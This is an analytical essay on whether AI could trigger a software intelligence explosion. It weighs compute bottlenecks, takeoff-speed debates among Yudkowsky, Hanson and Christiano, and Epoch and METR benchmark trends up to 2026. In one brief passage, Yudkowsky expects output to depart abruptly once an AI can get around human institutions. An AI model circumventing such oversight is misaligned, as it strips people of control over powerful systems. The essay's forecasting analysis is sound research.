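Economists have general reasons to expect a low elasticity. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) apply an idea from the economist William Baumol to AI. They suggest that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the usual example. Technology made food and televisions cheap but did much less for healthcare and education. People still need both, so they take up a growing share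 of income and hold back overall growth.

Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), calls such activities weak links. A desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but it has not made its owner 100 million times as productive. Jones still thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, with weak links slowing the acceleration. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed bottlenecks and other objections and similarly concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it.

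This is stronger evidence about the economy than about AI research. An AI company can improve its software without waiting for hospitals or schools to become more productive. It has fewer weak links than the economy does, and computing power is the most obvious one.

### Smaller and better experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the most detailed reply to the computing objection. Critics of the explosion hypothesis took an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which would cap the speed-up in progress at about fivefold. Estimates for other parts of the economy imply caps from about 2 to 100. Forethought objects that these estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe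 the effect of adding more workers, not smarter ones. The median guess among eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

Forethought's more important reply is that better software would also make experiments need less computing power, so the number of experiments would grow along with research labour and a low σ would matter little.

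The sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those near the frontier, which keep getting bigger. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible, apparently without slowing algorithmic progress. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence that a fixed stock of chips would be enough, because the computing power available for smaller experiments grew throughout that period.

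Much therefore depends on whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. Josephson considers this a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Some recent evidence weighs against the explosion hypothesis. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses, retrained older kinds of model with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If scale-independent progress were the only kind available on a fixed stock of chips, r would be about 0.1.

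Other evidence is much more favourable. According to another estimate that Tadepalli uses, the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, though this estimate covers only a few open models over a short period. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) accepts that innovations which depend on scale create a computing bottleneck, but argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress and that correcting this makes an explosion more likely. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

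Forethought also finds low ceilings implausible in themselves. It doubts that the ceiling on AI software progress with unlimited superintelligent researchers is below ten times today's pace, and has some doubts about any ceiling below 30 times. With equal weights, a ceiling above 30 requires a σ above about 0.83. Forethought's doubts are a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as stopping bad experiments early and optimising every part of the system. Forethought admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

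The paper's overall estimate is a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the bottlenecks. It defines an explosion as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. The estimate seems reasonable given how little has been measured, although the range is wide enough that people with very different views could accept it.

### Waiting for results

Even cheap experiments take time, and researchers have to wait for an experiment to finish before they can build on it. Ho and Whitfill note that the standard growth equation, however, sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts enormous progress almost immediately.

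Suppose a round of research takes 60 days, with 20 days of thinking and 40 days of running experiments. Infinitely fast thinkers would shorten it to 40 days, a speed-up of only 1.5 times. They could also design shorter experiments, and if those took ten days, the speed-up would be sixfold. The time needed to run experiments therefore sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, but each round could still achieve a great deal, particularly if millions of researchers had chosen the experiments.

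### More chips

The stock of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If σ is below 1 and labour is unlimited, research effort eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. Research inputs have already been roughly tripling each year, so progress would return to about its old rate, but from a higher level.

The size of that gain follows from r. With r at 1, a permanent 16-fold rise in research effort eventually makes software 16 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Software efficiency has recently tripled each year, so this is worth about two and a half years of ordinary progress. At σ = 0.5 the gain is only twofold, or seven to eight months of progress. This is the temporary acceleration described earlier, and its size depends almost entirely on σ. (If better software also makes experiments cheaper, the gain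 is larger.)

Chip growth might not last, either. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also say the economy might grow too slowly to keep paying for more computing.

### Benthall's limits on prediction

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues for a different kind of limit, set by the nature of inference. He starts from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, growth approaches a straight line.

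To find out which is more realistic, Benthall looks at prediction, which he takes to be part of any kind of intelligence. He imagines a machine that predicts by applying Bayes' rule and lists the ways it could improve:

- It could calculate more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one except by learning from data.
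- It could get better data, which has no obvious limit, but it has to collect the data from the outside world.

A machine that only rewrites its own code eventually runs out of improvements. After that, it needs more chips or data to keep improving, and both may get harder to obtain.

This is a sound argument against unlimited self-improvement by thought alone. It gives little indication of how soon the limits would matter, because Benthall doesn't estimate how far real systems are from perfect inference or from the best use of their hardware. If they are a factor of a million away, his argument is compatible with a very large explosion. He concedes that the argument isn't decisive.

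Data is also less of an obstacle in AI research than in most sciences. Researchers can test a training method by running it on a computer, so in AI research Benthall's data limit is largely a limit on computing power. An AI studying ageing or the economy would have to wait for cells to divide or people to act. An explosion in AI research could therefore improve AI much less at predicting the rest of the world than at AI research itself.

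### Which limits could prevent an explosion

Computing power is the limit most likely to prevent a software intelligence explosion. It would if σ is well below 1 and progress depends on experiments that need more computing power as frontier models grow. Tasks that only humans can do could also prevent an explosion, but only if AI takes them over very slowly. If AI just learns the last few tasks later than the others, the explosion would be delayed. Waiting for experiments and building chips would also delay an explosion, and would slow it once it had begun.

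Physical limits on efficiency and Benthall's limits on inference would mainly limit how far an intelligence explosion could go. So would a σ only slightly below 1, since even σ = 0.9 would let research effort grow to as much as 512 times today's level. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate how far the process would go before it fizzled out. They give about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their calculations probably overstate the explosion's size, because Forethought's recent work on the subject assumed σ = 1, which Forethought now considers likely to be a bit too high.

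## Whether the change would be sudden or gradual

Davidson and Houlden think a software intelligence explosion might fit several years of AI progress into one. People could still disagree about how sudden that was, because "sudden" can mean two things. It can mean a jump, where one new system lands far above the trend with nothing in between, or a fast but continuous acceleration, where each system is only slightly better than the last but the time between systems shrinks from months to weeks or days. People who expect neither think change will be slow, with years or decades to react to each stage.

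An intelligence explosion requires accelerating progress but not a sudden jump in capability. The hyperbola in the earlier worked example passes through every level of capability as it rises. Evidence that technologies rarely jump is therefore not, by itself, evidence against an explosion. It weakens only the versions of the hypothesis in which a jump starts the explosion, such as a single discovery that turns a mediocre AI into a brilliant one. Jumps can also happen without explosions. Nuclear weapons were vastly more powerful than earlier bombs, but they couldn't help design their successors, and the largest ever tested was detonated in 1961.

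### A continuous chain reaction

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) begins with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The team raised it by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. As long as the factor stayed below 1, the neutron count rose after each pull and then levelled off. After the last pull the factor was 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, by which time it had risen about 16,000-fold.

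The reactor's control rod moved smoothly, and so did the neutron count. But once the neutron multiplication factor passed 1, the count grew exponentially instead of leveling off as it had before. Someone who had watched only the earlier rises would have expected this one to level off too.

The reactor also shows how much the time between neutron generations matters. About 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and because the reaction could not sustain itself without them, the delay slowed its growth. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same factor of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

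Yudkowsky says he uses the multiplication factor to sort opinions about AI, not to argue that AI resembles uranium. If the returns on reinvested intelligence are well below 1, self-improvement fizzles. If they are slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, a view he roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. If they are far above 1 and the reinvestment is quick, a single AI system can race ahead by rewriting its software or getting more computers.

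### Hanson's doubts about a lone inventor

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about that last possibility on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that UberTool, an imaginary company, had even a tiny chance of succeeding. UberTool plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and stay hidden until it can dominate most industries.

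The closest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand. Hanson says Engelbart understood where computing was going long before almost anyone else. But his tools don't seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

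Hanson argues that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, the leading project depends on everyone else's discoveries, its own discoveries leak out, and no project gets very far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important thing was how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. In the 2013 report he added that farming, science and computers all raised human output without letting people enlarge or rewire their brains, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

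I think Hanson has the stronger argument about a single small, secret team. But his argument applies less to an explosion across a whole industry, or inside a company that runs a million AI researchers. Such a company could generate thousands of small insights without outside help, provided the copies don't all have the same ideas. Hanson expects the world economy to eventually double every few weeks or months, so he and Yudkowsky disagree more about who gets ahead than about whether growth speeds up.

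### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument for a sudden change comes from evolution. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and their brains are still built in much the same way. Yet humans have reached the Moon, while chimpanzees have made no progress toward spaceflight, which suggests that small changes in the design of a mind may produce large jumps in ability.

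In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, Yudkowsky argues that some small changes to a mind must greatly expand its abilities, and that AI developers might come across one. Evolution works by adding genes, he says, and not very many of them separate humans from chimpanzees. Those few changes gave humans abilities in many areas at once, including tasks their ancestors never faced, such as building nuclear power plants. He also cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He says it added little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in playing strength.

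Yudkowsky's 2013 report uses the fossil record for a different purpose, to estimate returns. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that steps up in intelligence didn't become exponentially harder. He admits that this version of the argument is heavily oversimplified. In a post introducing the report, he also warns against deriving a formula for intelligence from skull size. Bigger brains evolved because extra brain tissue was becoming more worthwhile, presumably due to better wiring.

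Paul Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building up a culture, so it isn't surprising that a few simple changes made humans far better at both. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they should find the simple changes as they go along, and usefulness should rise more smoothly. Christiano also points out that evolution favours what helps an individual now, whereas much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to whole groups over many generations.

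Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, examines this reply in detail and ends up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. A comment on Ngo's piece frames the disagreement as being about whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, there may be simple changes that do something similar for neural networks. If only complicated changes would have worked, it isn't clear why developers should expect to find them.

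Christiano's reply weakens the analogy by explaining why AI might not follow the path that evolution took, but as Yudkowsky says, it doesn't show that AI will progress smoothly. The argument from chimpanzees shows that a jump in general ability is possible, but it relies on a single lineage in which the "jump" took millions of years. AI systems have since filled in much of the range between weak and strong on general measures like the ECI, which is closer to what Christiano would predict, though the discovery of a missing component could still cause a jump.

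### Doublings of world output

The terms "slow" and "fast" cause much confusion in this debate. AI Impacts lists the definitions from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano proposed a definition that people could check, based on economic output. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expects a slow takeoff by this definition, and he also expects output to double over eight years before it first doubles within two.

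To double in four years, world output would have to grow about 19% a year, several times the recent rate. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore very fast by ordinary standards, and most economists would find it hard to believe.

Christiano's main argument is that a worse version of something is usually easier to build. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a fairly powerful one, and it should already be worth a great deal. This applies to self-improvement as well, since the weaker AI would also help with AI research, just less. The world will therefore already be changing quickly when the incredibly powerful AI arrives. Christiano thinks the historical record supports him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

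*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model of what his definition allows. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. I've set human output at a constant 100:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
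| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and a little ordinary human growth would push it past double. So this counts as a slow takeoff, even though AI barely shows up in the economic statistics three years before output doubles in a single year.

If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first year in which total output doubles is the one that AI begins at an eighth of human output. Over the previous four years, AI has added only about 12% to the total. No four-year doubling has come first, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI output has followed a smooth exponential throughout. His definition measures how quickly AI overtakes the economy and doesn't distinguish a jump from rapid continuous growth.

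In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky grants that there is always some earlier, slightly worse system, but argues that it need not be useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none was a powered aircraft that flew 80% slower. Similarly, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes most of the time. He expects world output to stay close to its trend until an AI is powerful enough to get around human institutions altogether, and then to depart from it abruptly.

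The two disagree more about whether each step will be worth something than about whether the technology will improve in steps. The value of a partial advance probably varies by field. An AI that does half of a programmer's tasks saves the programmer a lot of time, while a half-developed vaccine protects nobody. AI research looks more like programming, which favours Christiano's view of how the feedback loop would start. His prediction about world output is shakier because it also depends on factories, hospitals and governments quickly adopting the earlier, less capable systems.

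### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

One of the few predictions in the debate that anyone could check soon was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's post of early 2022, records that he gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

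In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard, one point short of gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that a year later OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold. The model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google's gold followed within days. Both companies' models solved five of the six problems and missed the last, which was the hardest under Christiano's rules. A comment under Christiano's post says he confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

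Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so by Bayes' rule the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by 2 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky about two-thirds of the weight. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and the same person's trust in him would have risen only from 50% to 52%. Even the shift to two-thirds is probably too large, because each man had thought about the question for only a few hours. Neither expected the result, and a commenter who gave it a 30% chance at the time made a better forecast than either of them.

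The result's implications for takeoff are less clear. Before it happened, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. This implies he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, he must have put it at roughly 13% if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if not.

But in the same post he lists reasons why the bet would provide little evidence about continuity. Hardly anyone had worked on machine theorem proving, so there was no trend to break, and the field had little economic value. He expected steady progress mainly in crowded fields where people invest heavily. A silver medal followed by a gold the next year also looks more like quick progress than a jump. I think the result is fair evidence that capabilities can arrive sooner than careful people expect, but very weak evidence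 that they arrive without intermediate steps.

### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano's appeal to history depends on how often technologies have jumped. AI Impacts counted the jumps in nearly 40 technological trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the length of bridges, and Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

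Researchers found ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century's worth of technological progress at once. These included the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a new superconductor in 1987 and the George Washington Bridge. Nuclear weapons delivered several thousand years of progress in explosive power by weight. Dozens of other events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

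The researchers looked for trends where a jump seemed likely, partly by asking people for examples, so the true frequency across all technologies is probably lower than ten in 40 or so trends. Many of the trends also cover long periods. If they averaged a century each, which is only my guess, a jump of this size occurred about once in every 400 years of trend data.

Large jumps in technology are uncommon but not extremely rare. Some came from a new method, such as sending a message by wire instead of by ship. Others came from building something much bigger, like the steamship *Great Eastern* in 1858. AI could likewise jump through a new kind of algorithm or an unusually large training run.

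The study is hard to apply to AI, though, because it measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span, which counted as more than a century of progress because spans had been growing so slowly. METR's time horizon has doubled every six to seven months over the long run, so the same proportional gain would count as about half a year. A model with a horizon ten times as long as the previous best would be a startling break, but by AI Impacts' measure it would be a jump of less than two years. For a hundred-year jump, the horizon would have to grow by a factor with more than 50 digits. The historical record therefore can't rule out jumps in AI that would matter a great deal.

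### Davidson's intermediate forecast

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate the speed of a takeoff without assuming any jumps. He measured it as the time it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This period starts earlier than takeoff in the sense used elsewhere here, because AI that can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work may be far from doing most AI research.

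The model uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used in training with the quality of the algorithms. Davidson estimates how much more of it the final AI needs than the 20% AI, and how fast it will grow. The length of the takeoff is roughly the first number divided by the second, when both are counted in factors of ten:

| Case | Extra effective compute needed | Growth per year | Length of takeoff |
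|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10-fold | 100-fold | about 6 months |
| Central | about 3,000-fold | about 20-fold | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 100-million-fold | about 3-fold | about 16 years |

The model also assumes that better AI speeds up AI research. As Scott Alexander explains in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the early stages therefore take slightly less time than people would naively expect, and the late stages take much less. Alexander contrasts this with a world in which one key insight suddenly turns pattern-matching programs into real intelligence.

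This is an intermediate view, in which progress is smooth, as Christiano expects, but in the faster cases comes close to the speed Yudkowsky expects. For AI research alone, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about a 10% chance that going from 20% to full automation takes less than a year, a 30% chance that it takes less than three years, and a 70% chance that it takes less than ten.

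How sudden the change would be depends heavily on how much computing the final AI needs. Davidson's median guess was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. If the median were 10^31 instead, he would give a 40% chance to a takeoff across the whole economy lasting less than a year, and a 70% chance to one lasting less than three years. Such a low requirement would also bring full automation sooner, so in his model early arrival is a reason to expect a fast takeoff.

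I find this the most useful of the gradual models because a reader can see which inputs produce a short takeoff. Its weakest input is the gap between 20% and 100% automation, which ranges from tenfold to 100-million-fold across Davidson's cases. A missing component would amount to a very small gap, so the model allows for a jump under its aggressive settings.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work.

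Narayanan and Kapoor compare the adoption of AI to that of electric power. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around electricity and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face similar delays, especially in fields like medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence. They think the largest economic effects will take decades even if AI methods keep improving quickly.

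This seems right about hospitals and courts, but it mostly concerns the effects of an intelligence explosion, not whether one can happen. An AI company can use its own new model for research as soon as it is ready, without a regulator's approval, and its staff already know the technology. If the feedback loop is strong enough, a few companies could have far more capable models while most offices were still working out how to use the previous version.

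Some of their claims do oppose the hypothesis itself. They doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise without limit, and they think that in some tasks AI could do little better than trained people already do. In forecasting elections, for example, much of the remaining error may be due to chance. That would limit what superintelligence could do in such fields, but it wouldn't stop AI from getting much better at designing algorithms.

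Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. They agreed that AI that can do almost everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon, but they still disagree about whether that is likely. So the "normal technology" view is partly a forecast that such AI is a long way off, and fast progress towards it would count against the forecast even if adoption stayed slow.

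Slow adoption is a bigger problem for Christiano's prediction than for Yudkowsky's. Christiano's prediction requires useful but imperfect AI to spread through the economy fast enough to double world output in four years. Yudkowsky expects institutions to hold such AI back, so he predicts that output will stay near its trend almost until the end. Modest growth is therefore consistent both with AI remaining a normal technology and with an explosion being about to start. Slow adoption could still prevent an explosion if AI companies sold too little to pay for the chips they need for research.

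## Whether measured AI progress has accelerated

Runaway growth requires the rate of AI progress to keep rising. Measurements from 2022 to 2026 are good enough to check whether it has risen, which is a separate question from whether AI caused any rise.

### The break in 2024

The clearest evidence comes from the ECI. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then compared fitting those records with a single straight line and with two straight lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

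Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one because they have more freedom, so Epoch AI used measures that penalise the extra freedom. On the stricter measure, the data favoured a break by 5.7 to 1, which would raise the probability of a break from 50% to 85% for someone who started at even odds. When Epoch AI redrew its sample of models at random many times, most estimates of the speed-up fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and most estimates of the break's date fell between March 2023 and August 2024. The pace therefore very probably rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

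This test left out smooth curves, which can accelerate without any break. In April 2026 Epoch AI added them and tested four measures of capability. Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On these three, the best fit was one line for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and another for all other models. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. However, there was only about a year of earlier data, so a break would have been easy to miss.

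The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The case for acceleration is strong for this kind of work and much weaker for AI in general.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate for reasoning models at 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the others. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, set the newest record with an ECI of 162.5, half a point above the trend line. No model in the data from the following two months beat it, but such pauses are normal. For example, 15 weeks passed between the records of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier analysis put the old rate at 8.3 rather than 6, largely because it included the climb to GPT-4, while the newer analysis starts at GPT-4. The apparent size of the acceleration therefore depends on whether that climb counts as part of the old trend.

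The rate doesn't seem to have risen again since. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose by 14.8 points a year, and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 by 14.9. If each five-point gain had taken 10% less time than the one before, as in the earlier invented example of runaway growth, the record would have reached about 167 by June 2026. That is above Claude Fable 5's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which is some evidence against even mild runaway growth. The evidence isn't conclusive, because o1-mini's score is also uncertain, and a value near the top of its range would lower the prediction to about 165, within Claude Fable 5's interval.

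### A step or a steeper slope

A sudden improvement can raise the level of a trend without changing its rate. If a company trains one model with ten times the usual computing power and then resumes its earlier rate of increase, the next few scores will be high, and a line fitted across the jump will be steeper than the underlying trend. Later models are needed to show whether the rate has changed, because their lead over the old trend will keep growing if it has and stay the same if it hasn't.

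Reasoning models brought both a one-time jump in scores and faster progress afterward. On Epoch AI's two trend lines, they started 4.7 points above the other models in September 2024, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. If only the jump had occurred, the top score in June 2026 would have been about five points above the old trend line. Claude Fable 5 is nearly 19 points above that line, which reaches only about 144 when extended to that month.

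Nobody can tell from a single new model whether progress has accelerated, which is why early results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused so much argument in spring 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that outsiders put the model at about 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), close to the trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it looked like six months of progress in two. A reader commented under the post that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores. If so, the disagreement is mostly about which earlier models to compare it with. Anthropic's previous models had been behind the leaders on the ECI, so a big jump for the company could be an ordinary one for the industry.

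Mythos would be a one-time jump if the result was a fluke, if Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, or if it had trained an unusually large model. The price, about five times as high, suggests that the model was unusually large. Mythos would be the start of lasting faster progress if AI had learned general skills for long tasks or had begun to greatly speed up Anthropic's research. Todd found a fluke or a large model the most plausible, and proposed watching whether the next big releases were also above trend.

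GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's line in April and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June, but GPT-5.6 Sol was two points below it in July. The first two models helped determine the line, so their closeness to it is partly automatic. Still, if the slope had really changed in April, the summer's models should have been further above the line. This evidence covers only publicly available models. The next section examines the estimate, based on Anthropic's own index, that progress inside the company has nearly doubled in pace.

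### Doubling times and start dates

METR's time horizon also shows faster growth, but the size of the change depends on which models go into the fit. The trend since 2019 is one doubling every six to seven months. Starting later gives much shorter doubling times, and so does using the newer of METR's two sets of tasks, as the figures from METR (2026) show:

| Start of the data | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
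|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's doubling times are shorter for later start dates, which could reflect either a single break in the trend or progress that keeps getting faster. Suppose the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025. The average doubling time would be 5.4 months from the start of 2019, about 128 days from the start of 2023, and about 107 days from the start of 2024, not far from METR's figures. A smooth upward curve would also give shorter doubling times for later starts, so a forecaster can't tell from the sequence alone which one happened.

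Starting a trend line at a later date avoids mixing an old trend with a new one. But it leaves fewer models, so each one affects the result more, and someone who chooses the date after looking at the chart may well choose a low point. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first suggestion of a faster trend since 2024 relied on only six data points.

Changing the tasks also had a large effect. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This adds between 1.3 and 1.9 doublings to the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties and so a slightly different trend.

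The trend also depends on the success rate used. According to a comment under *METR Time Horizons*, the 80% horizon barely moved after GPT-4, rose sharply when companies expanded a new kind of training, and returned to its old slope after the release of o3. That would be a one-time jump, but the next data point fits this pattern badly. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, and Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, from two months earlier, one hour. Two doublings in two months is far faster than any of METR's trends, though four hours is less than the six that Todd had expected from Anthropic's index.

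### When METR ran out of long tasks

By then the measurements had become very hard to interpret. METR (2026) warned in a February progress report that models had nearly saturated even its expanded set of tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the 50% horizon of an early Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

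To find a 50% horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model passes nearly everything, a handful of long tasks determines where the fitted curve crosses 50%, and one more success or failure can move that point a long way. The interval for Mythos covers 2.7 doublings, or about eight months of progress at one doubling every 89 days, so a model exactly on trend and a model several months ahead could easily get the same result.

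METR has too few long tasks to measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably, so estimates in that range are poor evidence of either further acceleration or a slowdown. Adding longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because METR pays skilled people to complete them first.

### Success at real research tasks

AI companies can avoid the shortage of test tasks by looking at what their own staff ask AI to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, as judged by an AI classifier, with the tasks grouped by how long a human would probably need. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several groups. But people still did a lot of steering, and someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

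OpenAI followed this in November with a longer series and a revised method, and Google DeepMind included a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini Argon. Naam based the 80% horizons given earlier on these charts, with 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reported because he allowed for errors in the agents' tools as well as for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The horizons he gets from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours.

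Much of this gap could come from whose working time is counted. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures assume such an expert, the remaining gaps are only about threefold and fourfold. Naam considers this difference too small to explain the gaps. It can't fully explain them, but it could account for most of each gap, measured in doublings.

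Another part probably comes from how the benchmarks define success. METR asked maintainers of software projects to review code that recent agents had written for a popular benchmark, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the automatic tests.

An 80% horizon in real work is also sensitive to small errors. Suppose agents succeed at 84% of five-minute tasks and lose two percentage points each time the length doubles, so they reach 80% at 20 minutes. If the classifier had wrongly marked 2% of all sessions as failures, the true horizon would be 40 minutes. Naam says that such uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much, and it would take many errors of this size to close the gaps of 33 and 41 times.

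The gap is good evidence that today's AI can't be trusted to do a day of research on its own, and that forecasts based directly on benchmark scores predict autonomous work too early. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 15 months at the fastest rate in METR's table and almost three years at the long-run rate.

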